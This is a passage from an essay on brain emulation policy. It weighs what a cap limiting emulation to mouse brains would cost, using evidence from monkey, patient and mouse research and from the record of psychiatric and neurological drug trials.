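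The mechanism that holds a memory may be more general. Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues (2019) trained mice to remember for a second or so whether to lick left or right, and briefly disturbed their frontal cortex with light during the wait. The activity usually returned to the pattern for the planned lick, but occasionally it settled into the pattern for the other side, and the mouse then licked the wrong way. This is strong evidence that the circuit has two stable states and stores the choice by staying in one of them. Researchers could use an emulated mouse to find out which connections create those states.

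Monkeys are imperfect stand-ins for people here as well. *Brain activity, disruption, and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* (2026), a summary from the Japanese brain-research programme Brain/MINDS, reports that macaques use broad prefrontal networks when they plan ahead, while humans rely mainly on one area, the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex.

### Control of single fingers

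In 1968 Donald Lawrence and Hans Kuypers cut the pyramidal tracts, the bundles of fibres that run from the cortex to the spinal cord, in macaques. The animals learned to walk and climb again but never regained the ability to move their fingers individually. In primates some of these fibres connect directly to the neurons that drive the hand muscles, while adult mice have almost no such connections.

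Zirong Gu and colleagues found in 2017 that mice grow direct connections from the cortex to motor neurons soon after birth, and that a molecular signal then eliminates them. Mutant mice lacking part of that signal kept the connections and were more dexterous than normal mice. A modeller could therefore add these connections to a mouse emulation, though the emulation would still control a paw instead of a hand.

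Primates recover motor skills much less well after a stroke than rodents do, and nobody yet knows why, according to EARA's *Monkeys are essential in key areas of neuroscience* (2026), a news item from an association that promotes animal research. An emulated mouse would presumably recover as well as a real one, so it would be a poor model for studying why primates recover less well.

Paralysed patients with implanted electrodes can supply some of the data on speech. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* describes recordings from the hand area of motor cortex in two people with tetraplegia. Neurons there changed their firing when the volunteers spoke or moved their tongue, lips or jaw, contrary to the textbook map in which each major body region has its own strip of cortex. The population activity during speech shared two features with activity recorded during arm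 movements in earlier studies, so some principles of movement control may apply across tasks and perhaps across species.

### Language

No animal can substitute for a person in experiments on these functions. The best single-cell evidence comes from patients awake during brain surgery, much of it recorded with Neuropixels probes, which are thin silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites.

Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, recorded 272 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of five patients, who spoke a total of 4,263 words. In the half-second before a patient said a word, the firing of 127 neurons (47%) reflected the sounds in it. Some neurons changed their firing before sounds made with the lips, such as *p* and *b*, and others before sounds made at the back of the mouth, such as *k* and *g*. Three of the patients also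 listened to words, and mostly different neurons tracked the sounds they heard.

In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) studied how neurons in a nearby region encode meaning. They recorded 287 neurons in 13 patients, using Neuropixels for 154 neurons in three patients and older tungsten electrodes for the rest. Forty-eight neurons responded selectively to categories of meaning such as food, animals or actions. From these cells alone, a decoder identified a word's category 36% of the time, against 11% by chance. The cells became less selective when patients heard the same words in random order, so their responses depended on context as well as on the word itself.

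Listening also engages the superior temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain. Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues recorded 685 neurons there, at nine sites in eight patients (*Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, 2023). One feature of speech, such as pitch or a group of consonants, dominated at each site, but neighbouring cells also responded to other features. A model with 44 speech features predicted the cells' firing only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.18.

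These recordings show which cells are active, but not what would happen without them. Surgeons disrupt speech on purpose when they pass current through a patch of cortex to find the areas they must spare, but the current affects many thousands of neurons at once. No surgeon could silence only the cells that fire before a *k* to find out whether the patient then says *t* instead, but this would be an easy experiment in an emulated human brain. Researchers could learn general lessons from a mouse emulation about how neurons process sound and learn sequences, but not how they plan words, because mice don't speak.

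### Reports of experience

Some experiments depend on subjects describing what they experienced. In *Movement intention after parietal cortex stimulation in humans* (2009), Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the cortex of seven awake patients. Weak current in the parietal lobe gave patients an urge to move. Stronger current convinced them that they had moved, although their muscles had stayed inactive. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients' limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved. Researchers observing a monkey would have seen the movements but not the urges or the mistaken beliefs.

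Animals can give a crude substitute for a report. After damage to the visual cortex, some people can point to objects that they say they cannot see, a condition called *blindsight*. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig trained monkeys with similar damage to press one panel for a light and another for no light. In *Blindsight in monkeys* (1995), they found that the animals could reach accurately for lights in the affected half of the visual field, yet pressed the "no light" panel when shown the same lights. The monkeys needed long training to answer that one yes-or-no question, whereas a human patient can answer questions that nobody thought of before the experiment.

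In *Xenocortical mice* (2026), the law scholar Nita Farahany and the neuroscientist Anil Seth call verbal report the "gold standard" for detecting consciousness in humans. Unlike a mouse or monkey emulation, a human emulation could give such reports while researchers traced every neural event that led to them. But a cap exists to prevent emulations of this kind, which could describe their pain.

### Where the monkey mattered and where the mouse was enough

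In 1982 several young people in California became rigid and almost unable to move after injecting a home-made opioid. It contained MPTP, a chemical that destroys the dopamine-producing neurons that die in Parkinson's disease. Monkeys given MPTP develop a very similar condition. Rats largely resist the chemical, and mice are affected only by large doses and rarely develop lasting tremor or rigidity.

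Recordings from treated monkeys pointed to overactivity in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. To test whether this overactivity caused the symptoms, Hagai Bergman, Thomas Wichmann and Mahlon DeLong destroyed the nucleus on one side of the brain in monkeys with MPTP parkinsonism (*Reversal of experimental parkinsonism by lesions of the subthalamic nucleus*, 1990). This reduced immobility, rigidity and tremor in the limbs on the opposite side. The result was striking because surgeons had considered the nucleus an unattractive target, since strokes there can make a person's limbs fling about violently.

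Alim-Louis Benabid's team in Grenoble had already found in patients that rapid electrical pulses to the thalamus suppress tremor much as a lesion does, but the surgeon can switch the pulses off. In 1993 Abdelhamid Benazzouz and colleagues showed that pulses to the subthalamic nucleus relieved symptoms in MPTP monkeys, and the Grenoble team then began to implant electrodes there in patients. Deep brain stimulation of this nucleus is now a standard treatment for advanced Parkinson's disease.

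The theory behind that target proposed that the striatum controls movement through two pathways, one that promotes it and one that suppresses it. In 2010 Alexxai Kravitz and colleagues tested this directly in mice. They activated each pathway separately using optogenetics, a method that makes selected neurons respond to light. Activating the suppressing pathway made healthy mice freeze and move slowly. Activating the promoting pathway restored movement in mice that had lost their dopamine neurons. Mice were enough for this test because mammals share the circuit, and the genetic tools for studying it worked best in mice. They were less suited to choosing a surgical target, because surgeons needed to see the patients' own symptoms improve without dangerous side effects.

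### What emulation would add

A faithful emulation of any species' brain has three experimental advantages over the living brain. One is a complete record of neural activity. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no existing method records the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Khanna and colleagues recorded an average of 54 neurons per patient. With an emulation of a human brain, they could follow a planned word from the first cells that represent it to the muscles of the tongue.

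Another advantage is repetition from an identical starting state. A living brain is never in the same state twice, so experimenters must average over many trials. Suppose a neuron's spike count varies between trials with variance σ², and a manipulation changes the average count by δ. To detect the change reliably, an experimenter needs roughly

*n* ≈ 16 σ²(1 − ρ)/δ²

trials with the manipulation and as many without it, where ρ is the correlation between the paired runs. In a living animal ρ is close to zero. For a neuron that fires ten spikes on average with a variance of ten, detecting a change of one spike then takes about 160 trials of each kind. An emulator can start both runs from the same saved state with the same random noise, which pushes ρ towards one and *n* towards a single pair.

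The benefit fades as the two runs drift apart. Michael London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex produces about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. Small changes can therefore spread quickly and lower ρ. Identical starts would be more useful for tracing a change's immediate effects than its effects several seconds later.

The last advantage is that the experimenter can undo a lesion. Buckley and colleagues needed a separate group of monkeys for each damaged region, so differences between individual animals made the effects of the lesions harder to compare. In an emulation, they could apply all five lesions to the same brain, singly and in every combination, and restore it exactly each time. Reversible methods such as cooling, drugs and optogenetics already exist for live animals, but they affect only the cells that the experimenter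 can reach, and the animal keeps learning while they act.

All three advantages apply only to mechanisms that the model contains. If the builders of an emulated human language area guessed its synaptic strengths, even a perfect recording of its activity would reflect those guesses. Researchers would need more recordings from patients to check the emulation.

| Function | What a mouse emulation could teach | What it would leave out | Best substitute |
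|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp vision | How attention changes neurons' responses | How the brain aims a fovea and interprets its detailed image | Live macaques, donated human eyes |
| Memory and rules | How a circuit holds a choice for seconds | How specialised prefrontal areas divide the work | Live macaques |
| Finger control | How motor cortex plans and learns a movement | Control of single fingers and poor recovery from stroke | Live macaques, patients with implants |
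| Language | General principles of hearing and sequence learning | Words, grammar and meaning | Awake surgical patients |
| Reports of experience | Nothing directly | The reports and their causes | Patients |

The loss is therefore smallest where a monkey can do the task and mice share the underlying mechanism. It is largest for language and verbal reports, because the only substitute is patients, whose surgeons decide where the electrodes go and how long they stay in. Most of that loss comes from forbidding human emulations. An emulated macaque would help with the top three rows, but live macaques can already be used for much of the same research.

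### Live primates in 2026

That substitute is now under political pressure. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter interviewed more than 40 scientists for a collection of articles on the subject. Its introduction, *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* (2026), describes how the US government moved over two years to replace animal research with methods such as computer models and organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention closed its primate programme. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, approached one of its primate centres, in Oregon, about becoming an animal sanctuary. The Transmitter reports that employees of the centre are campaigning against the change.

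The decline is only partial. Rise for Animals, a group that opposes animal experiments, complains in *NIH Is Building the Future* (2026) that NIH still funds seven national primate centres. The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026) describes flat budgets at those centres while China builds up its own primate research. Macaque experiments may therefore move abroad instead of ending.

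In *The neuroscience questions that need nonhuman primates* (2026), another article in the collection, Alissa de Chassey asked 17 neuroscientists what might remain unanswered without monkeys. EARA's summary groups the answers under vision, cognition, motor control, social behaviour and emotion, and development and ageing. All 17 had worked with primates and would be expected to value them highly, but the experiments above support their answers on vision, cognition and motor control. Social behaviour also belongs on the list, since The Transmitter's *Autism research involving monkeys contends with uphill battle* (2026) reports that macaques and marmosets show the core traits of autism better than mice can.

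Capping emulation at the mouse would lose more if live primate research shrinks, because that research is the best substitute for a monkey emulation. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The importance of non-human primate research*, heads of federal health agencies have argued that tools such as computer models could replace primate studies. A monkey emulation would be the most complete computer model of a monkey, so a government that relied on computer models to replace primate studies while capping emulation at the mouse would forbid the most complete replacement.

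This effect has a limit. A country that closed its primate laboratories too early would lose both the live-monkey experiments that can substitute for an emulation and the recordings modellers need to build one. A cap would then take away little, because researchers there would have had little chance of getting a monkey emulation even without it.

### Mice with a cortex grown from human cells

Researchers can also put human neurons into a mouse. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (2022), Revah, Gore and colleagues transplanted human tissue into newborn rats, where it had to compete with the animals' own cortex. Kaganovsky and colleagues at Stanford removed most of that competition in a study published in *Nature* in September 2026. They engineered mice to lack about 98% of their cortex and hippocampus and implanted human organoids in the first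 days after birth.

According to Farahany and Seth, three months later human-derived tissue made up 92% of the cortex by volume in the seven animals measured and had connected with the thalamus and other deep structures. The mice remembered which arm of a maze they had just explored, which mice without a cortex could not do, but they failed to learn some associations between stimuli that normal mice learn. Depriving them of oxygen damaged the human tissue and disturbed their gait, which makes them a possible model of cerebral palsy.

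The human tissue was still immature. It lacked mature layers and distinct areas, and slow waves of activity crossed all of it in about a tenth of a second, as in the cortex of a human fetus halfway through pregnancy. Farahany and Seth conclude that nothing so far suggests any ability beyond a rodent's. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich considers the integration well documented anatomically but not functionally. Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research says there that nobody can yet tell whether the hybrid reproduces human brain properties or only resembles them superficially.

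These mice could replace a human emulation for some questions about cells, such as how human neurons mature and how they respond to injury. If the tissue matures further, they could also show what the unusual ion channels of human neurons do in a living circuit. They can't replace it for language or verbal report, and they are unlikely to help us study prefrontal areas or finger control, since the graft has to fit inside a mouse's skull and work through a mouse's body.

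The cap would not cover these living animals. Yet Farahany and Seth think more mature grafts could plausibly support conscious experience, and ask whether that experience might have human-like qualities. A regulator who forbade primate emulations to prevent human-like suffering would have to decide whether to allow the same risk in a living mouse.

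## The clinical record: psychiatric and neurological treatments from mouse to patient

Drug developers already use live mice much as they might one day use an emulated mouse. They try a treatment on the animal and, if it works, move on to people. For brain disorders, mouse tests have had low *predictive validity*, meaning that results in mice have been a poor guide to results in patients. If they were a good guide, a mouse emulation would meet most of medicine's needs, and patients would lose little from a cap. But a human emulation would fix only some of the causes of the poor predictions, so how much patients would lose depends on why treatments fail.

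### How many treatments reach patients

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, pooled 122 systematic reviews of 367 treatments for 54 diseases. About a third of the reviews concerned the nervous system. Of the 281 treatments first tried in animals at least ten years earlier, half had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomised controlled trial and 5% regulatory approval. Of the 16 treatments for mental disorders, half had reached human studies and none had won approval, though 16 is a small sample. Reviews of this kind may also favour fields where something has already succeeded, in which case the true rates are lower.

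Work on injured rodents has a similar record. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of 1,257 studies of acute injury, traced 20% of them to later human trials. Of 83 drugs with a known outcome, only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the injury studied, and another 29 had approval for some other use.

The odds are of the same order when counted from the first human trial. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analysed 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each one a drug aimed at one disease. A programme entering Phase I, which mainly tests safety, had a 6.7% chance of approval. The chance was 5.3% in neurology and 8.8% in psychiatry. Only 28% of programmes passed Phase II, the hardest step and usually the first serious test of whether a drug works.

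Psychiatry's success rate has only recently risen above the average. According to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, it was 6.2% in 2006–2015, compared with an average of 9.6%, and was the lowest of any field outside cancer. The improvement doesn't necessarily mean mice have become better guides to mental illness. *Characteristics of Trials Preceding FDA Approval of Novel Psychiatric Drugs* lists 16 new psychiatric drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2013 and 2024. Eleven of them act on serotonin, noradrenaline or dopamine, as psychiatric drugs have since the 1950s. A company that modifies a known drug already has evidence from patients that the mechanism works.

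### Why agreement looks so high

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. This is compatible with 5% approval because of how they calculated it. For each of 62 treatments, they divided the share of clinical studies with a positive result, *h*, by the share of animal studies with a positive result, *a*. They then pooled the *h*/*a* ratios and got 0.86.

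This ratio can be high even when animal studies predict clinical results poorly. Suppose one treatment works in 80% of animal studies and 40% of clinical studies, so its clinical-to-animal ratio is 0.5. Another works in 40% of animal studies and 80% of clinical studies, so its ratio is 2. With equal weights on the usual logarithmic scale, the two ratios average exactly 1, although the animal results were misleading for both treatments. A stricter method checks whether animal and clinical results agree for each treatment. Pablo Perel and colleagues did this for six treatments and found agreement for three, according to the scoping review *Animal to human translation*.

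Animal and clinical studies can also agree because they share the same flaws. Early clinical studies are often small and lack a control group, so they overstate benefits, as weak animal studies do. In the data of Ineichen and colleagues, 79% of animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials. For mental disorders, the pooled ratio was only 0.60. For 31% of the treatments that reached people, the first animal study was published after the first clinical one, so it could not have predicted that result.

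Approval also depends on more than whether a drug works. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected 36 datasets on why drugs fail in human trials. On average, 77% of failures had biological causes, mostly weak benefits or safety problems, and about 23% had commercial, strategic or undisclosed causes. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that campaign against animal experiments or develop alternatives, but the team registered its search method in advance, and the split varied little between decades.

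### Fragile X, ALS and depression

Fragile X syndrome is the most common known single-gene cause of intellectual disability and autism. Patients lack a protein that limits the production of other proteins at synapses. In mice with the same defect, a receptor called mGluR5 triggers too much of this production, so a drug that dampens the receptor ought to help. In *Effects of AFQ056 on language learning in fragile X syndrome*, Berry-Kravis, Abbeduto and colleagues (2023) count more than 50 papers from over 20 laboratories in which this approach reversed abnormalities in mice or flies. No other drug target for a disorder of brain development has as much animal research behind it.

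Novartis tested the mGluR5 blocker mavoglurant (AFQ056) in 175 adults and 139 adolescents with fragile X syndrome, according to MDedge's *Mavoglurant disappoints in fragile X trials*, and Roche tested a similar drug in 183 patients. Neither drug beat placebo. The commentary *Challenges in developing therapies in fragile X syndrome* points out that these trials could have missed a real effect because they lasted only three months, used fixed doses and relied on caregivers' ratings of behaviour, which improved a great deal on placebo too. They also left out young children, whose brains might respond better.

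Berry-Kravis and colleagues designed a trial to remove these weaknesses. They first gave all the children, aged three to six, placebo for four months to reveal any placebo effect. They then randomly assigned 50 to mavoglurant and 49 to placebo, spent two months finding each child's best dose, and continued for six months while parents delivered a language-teaching programme. The main outcome was a score that independent raters gave to videos of the child communicating. The drug group did no better than the placebo group on this or any secondary measure, and only the placebo group improved significantly on the main score.

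One explanation came from further work on mice. Stoppel, McCamphill and colleagues (2021), in *mGluR5 Negative Modulators for Fragile X*, gave fragile X mice a related drug repeatedly and found that it stopped working. For example, the mice began having seizures in response to loud noise again. *Metabotropic Glutamate Receptor–Dependent Synaptic Plasticity in Age‐Related Neurodegenerative Disorders* summarises their evidence that this tolerance develops inside the cell, somewhere between the receptor and protein production. If children also develop tolerance, the mouse was a better model than the trials suggested, and researchers had dosed it too briefly. But some earlier mouse studies had reported greater benefits from longer treatment, so tolerance may not be the full explanation.

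Drugs for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) have failed in patients despite promising results in mice. ALS kills the motor neurons, and most patients die within a few years. The standard test animal is a mouse with many copies of a mutated human gene, *SOD1*. According to *Optimised and Rapid Pre-clinical Screening in the SOD1G93A Transgenic Mouse Model*, these mice selectively lose motor neurons and become progressively paralysed, as patients do. Several laboratories reported that the antibiotic minocycline made them live longer. Paul Gordon and colleagues then gave minocycline or placebo to 412 patients for nine months and reported in 2007 that those on the drug declined about 25% faster.

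A year later, Sean Scott and colleagues at the ALS Therapy Development Institute reported retesting more than 70 drugs in over 18,000 of these mice. None extended survival, including minocycline and seven other drugs with published benefits. The team traced the earlier successes to small groups of mice, littermates in the same group, and animals that lived longer regardless of treatment because they had lost copies of the mutated gene. It concluded that most of the published effects were probably noise. But the retesting also failed to detect a benefit from riluzole, which modestly prolongs patients' lives.

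Even a well-run experiment in these mice tests only the form of ALS caused by *SOD1* mutations, which accounts for about 2% of cases. *Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model* suggests that the mouse may be a good model of this inherited form and a poor one of the rest. The history of tofersen, a drug that suppresses production of the SOD1 protein, supports this. The drug prolonged the lives of *SOD1* mice and rats. A trial in 108 patients with *SOD1* mutations missed its main goal at 28 weeks, but the drug sharply lowered a blood marker of nerve damage. The FDA granted it accelerated approval for these patients in 2023.

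A recent failure in depression is harder to explain. Aticaprant blocks the kappa opioid receptor, which responds to stress and produces low mood when drugs activate it. In 2014 Linda Rorick-Kehn and colleagues at Eli Lilly reported that it worked in mice in the forced swim test, a standard test for antidepressants. Johnson & Johnson later tested it as an add-on for patients whose antidepressants had not helped enough. In the main analysis of a six-week Phase II trial, with 121 patients, it lowered depression scores by 2.1 points more than placebo on a 60-point scale. The company ended the Phase III programme in March 2025 because the drug was not effective enough. BioSpace's *5 Depression Trials That Failed in 2025* attributes the failure to the placebo response, which is large in depression because patients rate their own symptoms. A large placebo response makes it hard to tell a drug with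 a small benefit from one with none unless the trial is large enough.

### Insomnia and schizophrenia

Insomnia drugs that block orexin are a clear example of animal work that led to a treatment. Mice and people without orexin signalling develop narcolepsy, which suggested that blocking the signal for a few hours would help people sleep. In 2007 Catherine Brisbare-Roch and colleagues gave one such blocker, almorexant, to rats, dogs and healthy volunteers, and all three slept more. Side effects kept almorexant off the market, but three other orexin blockers reached it: suvorexant in 2014, lemborexant in 2019 and daridorexant in 2022. Three months into one trial of 930 patients, those on the higher dose of daridorexant spent about 18 minutes less awake during the night than those on placebo.

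Animal studies correctly identified the target and the direction of the effect. People with narcolepsy can suddenly lose muscle tone while awake, and drug developers feared that orexin blockers would cause the same attacks. The treated rats and dogs had none, and patients rarely do. The animal studies did not show how modest the benefit would be, or what dose would leave people fit to drive the next morning. The FDA rejected the higher doses that Merck had proposed for suvorexant because of the driving risk.

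Insomnia research was unusually easy to translate from animals to patients because the circuit involved lies mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where mice and humans are most alike, and because electrodes measure sleep in much the same way in both. Researchers therefore did not have to guess whether a rat's sleep was a good model of a patient's.

The FDA approved xanomeline-trospium for schizophrenia in September 2024. Xanomeline activates muscarinic receptors, which normally respond to the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Eli Lilly first developed it for Alzheimer's disease, and the strongest hint that it could treat psychosis came from patients. In a six-month trial of 343 patients that Norman Bodick and colleagues published in 1997, it reduced hallucinations and delusions, but about half of those on the highest dose dropped out because of side effects, mostly nausea and other stomach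 trouble.

Animal tests then supported the idea that xanomeline could treat psychosis. Rats can learn to move when they hear a tone that precedes a shock. Antipsychotics make them ignore the tone but leave them able to escape the shock, and xanomeline had the same effect. In mice, much of its antipsychotic-like effect depended on one receptor, M4. Karuna Therapeutics reduced the drug's stomach side effects by adding trospium, an old bladder drug that blocks muscarinic receptors in the body but barely enters the brain. Adding trospium relied on known pharmacology and required no model of schizophrenia.

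In a five-week trial of 252 patients, symptom scores fell by 21.2 points on the drug combination and 11.6 on placebo, on a scale from 30 to 210. A second trial, with 256 patients, gave a similar result. Animal work had not shown how many patients would respond, or whether the combination would help people already taking another antipsychotic. In 2025, a trial of the combination as an add-on missed its main goal.

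The mouse evidence about M4 also led to a failure. AbbVie's emraclidine enhances the action of M4 and largely spares the other muscarinic receptors, so it looked like a version of xanomeline with fewer side effects. In November 2024, AbbVie announced that the drug had done no better than placebo in two six-week trials with more than 700 patients in total. The effect in humans may also require M1, another receptor that xanomeline activates, or the dose may have been wrong or the placebo response too large. An emulation of a patient's brain could in principle distinguish the first explanation from the others. A mouse emulation would most likely have suggested that emraclidine would work, as the experiments in mice did.

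### Why treatments fail

The failures in these cases have three causes: flawed animal studies, differences between species, and disorders that doctors define by symptoms because nobody knows what produces them. More than one can apply to the same drug.

Many of the ALS results came from flawed studies. A perfect mouse emulation would remove most of the noise that misled those laboratories, because researchers could give the drug and the placebo to any number of identical copies of one mouse. A team could still report only its best result or test a drug for too short a time. Ordinary laboratories can already fix much of the problem with larger groups, random assignment and raters who don't know which animals received the drug.

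Some critics doubt that better studies would help. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, observes that more rigorous animal studies tend to find smaller effects, and argues that poor translation must therefore have deeper causes than poor study quality. But removing bias should also make measured effects smaller. If the ALS laboratories had found no benefit from minocycline, 412 patients would have been spared the trial. The observation therefore fits both explanations. Sueur's stronger evidence is that treatments keep failing across unrelated diseases even after decades of good animal research, as in traumatic brain injury.

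An emulated mouse would help test fragile X drugs only if it included the relevant chemistry inside cells. Tolerance to mGluR5 blockers develops there over repeated doses, while the minimal emulation reproduces spikes over fractions of a second. ALS is even harder to emulate because neurons die over months, and a model without that process would never develop the disease. Both mouse and human emulations would need much more biological detail to test drugs for these conditions.

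Species differences would remain even if every mouse study were perfect. Ineichen and colleagues recount that the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab worked in both animals and patients, but that some patients developed a dangerous brain infection from a virus that rodents don't carry. A human brain emulation would not have found this either, because it has no immune system and no viruses. It would help with differences in the brain itself, such as those in the cortex's serotonin receptors.

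Few psychiatric drug failures can be clearly traced to differences between mouse and human brains, because companies rarely learn why a drug failed. Drugs for the memory and reasoning problems of schizophrenia are plausible examples. Boehringer Ingelheim's iclepertin improved memory in rodents, but in 2025 it failed in three six-month trials with more than 1,800 patients. These problems involve the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which mice may lack. If that is why iclepertin failed, a human brain emulation might have revealed it, but so might experiments on live monkeys.

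The deepest problem in psychiatry is that the causes of its disorders are unknown. A doctor diagnoses major depression when a patient has had at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or loss of pleasure. Two patients can therefore share the diagnosis but only one symptom, and they may have different illnesses that need different drugs. Clinical Leader (2026) lists unclear biology and the reliance on symptoms to measure success among the main obstacles to new psychiatric drugs.

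### The forced swim test

The forced swim test shows why a better mouse would not solve this. Roger Porsolt and colleagues introduced it in 1977. The experimenter puts a mouse in a cylinder of water that it cannot climb out of. The mouse swims hard at first, then mostly floats, moving only enough to keep its head up. The experimenter times the floating, usually over the last four minutes of a six-minute test. Mice given an antidepressant tend to swim for longer.

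Porsolt interpreted floating as despair, but it could equally be a sensible way to save energy once a mouse has found no exit. Antidepressants also change a mouse's behaviour within an hour or so of a dose, while patients usually wait weeks to feel better, so the timing is wrong for a model of depression. Stimulants such as amphetamine make mice swim longer too, though they are not standard antidepressants. Researchers trusted the test because it responded to existing antidepressants, so it is best at finding more drugs like them.

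With a perfect emulation of the mouse, researchers could trace every spike that leads it to stop swimming and show exactly how aticaprant delays that moment. They still would not know whether anything in a depressed person corresponds to this process. A perfect emulation of a healthy person would not answer that question either. Unlike a mouse, it could report its mood, but common antidepressants have little effect on the mood of healthy people, so a useful drug might appear to do nothing.

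### One hundred candidates

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that companies put 100 candidate treatments for brain disorders into human trials. Chancellor's approval rates for neurology and psychiatry lie on either side of 7%, so about seven would win approval and 93 would fail. If the 77% from Filipova and colleagues applies here, about 72 of those failures would be biological. The other 21 would be commercial, strategic or undisclosed, and no emulation would prevent them.

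An emulation cannot turn a useless drug into a useful one. It can expose the useless drug early, so that the company tests another candidate in its place. If it screens out *R* of every 100 candidates, all of them doomed, and companies fill the empty places with others that pass the same screen, then 100 trials yield 700/(100 − *R*) successes in place of seven. The number of extra successes is

7*R*/(100 − *R*)

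Assume a perfect mouse emulation catches every failure due to flawed studies and no others, while a perfect emulation of a healthy human also catches those due to species differences. If the failures split evenly, each cause accounts for 24. The mouse emulation screens out 24 candidates, which gives 7 × 24/76, or 2.2 extra successes. The human emulation screens out 48, which gives 7 × 48/52, or 6.5 extra successes.

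| Assumed split of the 72 biological failures | Flawed studies | Species differences | Unknown causes | Extra successes with a mouse emulation | Extra successes with a healthy human emulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 24 | 24 | 24 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Mostly flawed studies | 48 | 12 | 12 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Mostly species differences | 12 | 48 | 12 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
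| Mostly unknown causes | 12 | 12 | 48 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Nobody has measured these shares, and the result depends heavily on them. Under the cap, we would lose up to nine or ten treatments per 100 trials if species differences dominate, and about one if unknown causes do. Psychiatry is probably closest to the last row, because nearly all of its diagnoses are based on symptoms. Neurology is more mixed, since doctors know what causes a stroke or an inherited form of ALS, but not what starts most cases of ALS.

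The differences in the table overstate the loss for two reasons. Biological failures include damage to the liver and other organs, which a brain emulation would not detect. Companies can also already detect some species differences with legal substitutes such as human tissue, scans that show whether a drug reaches its target, and human genetics. Eric Minikel and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a drug mechanism with genetic support is 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development as one without.

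In another respect, the table understates the loss. Some treatments that would help people presumably fail in mice, and companies drop them before any patient receives them, so they never appear among the 100 candidates. Researchers could find some of these treatments with a human emulation but not with a mouse emulation. Nobody knows how many there are, because they were never tested in people.

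### Whose brain to emulate

The main objection to relying on a human emulation for psychiatry is that a healthy person's brain is not a model of schizophrenia. Testing an antipsychotic on it would be like testing a painkiller on someone who is not in pain. To investigate the 48 failures with unknown causes in the last row, researchers would have to emulate patients or induce illness in a healthy emulation.

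Emulating patients could bring large gains. If these emulations revealed the causes of illness well enough to catch all 72 biological failures, 100 trials would yield 18 extra successes, whatever the split. Starting the drug and placebo runs from the same saved state would also reduce the noise of psychiatric trials. Gepirone, an antidepressant the FDA approved in 2023, had succeeded in only two of its 12 efficacy trials, according to *Characteristics of Trials Preceding FDA Approval of Novel Psychiatric Drugs*.

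Researchers would need more than one emulated patient, and perhaps hundreds, to find out which features cause schizophrenia and which are particular to one person. Geneticists have linked the illness to 287 regions of the genome, most with small effects, and patients differ widely in their symptoms and response to drugs. Each emulation would require a donated brain and recordings made while the donor was alive, but surgeons seldom have a reason to put electrodes into people with schizophrenia. Coarse models built from one patient's scans, such as those used to plan epilepsy surgery, would stay legal under the cap, but they lack the cellular detail needed to answer most questions about drugs.

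Making a healthy emulation ill would be hard. Researchers don't know which changes cause schizophrenia, so they can't program them in, and finding those causes is why they want the emulation. Many of the relevant genes probably act before birth or in childhood, so changing them in a copy of an adult brain would come too late to alter how its wiring grew. Researchers could instead give the emulation ketamine, which briefly produces some symptoms of psychosis in healthy people. But volunteers already take ketamine in legal experiments, and what researchers learn about its effects may not apply to schizophrenia.

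Stroke is more tractable, because researchers could delete the neurons that a stroke would kill from a human emulation and then test ways to restore speech or movement. The diagnosis would not be in dispute, and the researchers could restore the missing cells afterwards, but the emulation might still wake up unable to speak or to understand why.

The moral problem is greater in psychiatry, where treatments are often meant to relieve suffering itself. Researchers could test whether a drug relieves severe depression in an emulated person only if the emulation was severely depressed. A trial would also need copies that receive a placebo and stay ill, and it might take thousands of runs. The donor could agree to the scan before death, but that would not settle whether the emulation agrees to be ill day after day. A defender could reply that depression affects hundreds of millions of people, and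 that a few emulated patients might spare many of them years of illness. But real patients can leave a trial, and they may benefit from the drug themselves.

A regulator might compromise by allowing human emulations only if they are healthy and comfortable. On the assumptions in the last row of the table, that would bring about one more successful treatment per 100 trials than a mouse emulation would. Nearly 16 further successes per 100 trials would require emulating people who are ill.

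## Computer models of mouse and human brains built so far

Researchers already model the brains of ill people without emulating them. Some models of epilepsy patients divide the brain into about 160 regions and contain no neurons. The most detailed models are of rodent cortex and have millions of neurons with branching dendrites, but their builders had to guess most of the wiring. No model of a mammal's brain yet meets the minimum for an emulation, so the results so far give some idea of how much researchers could still do if emulation stopped at the mouse.

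### Rodent cortex with inferred wiring

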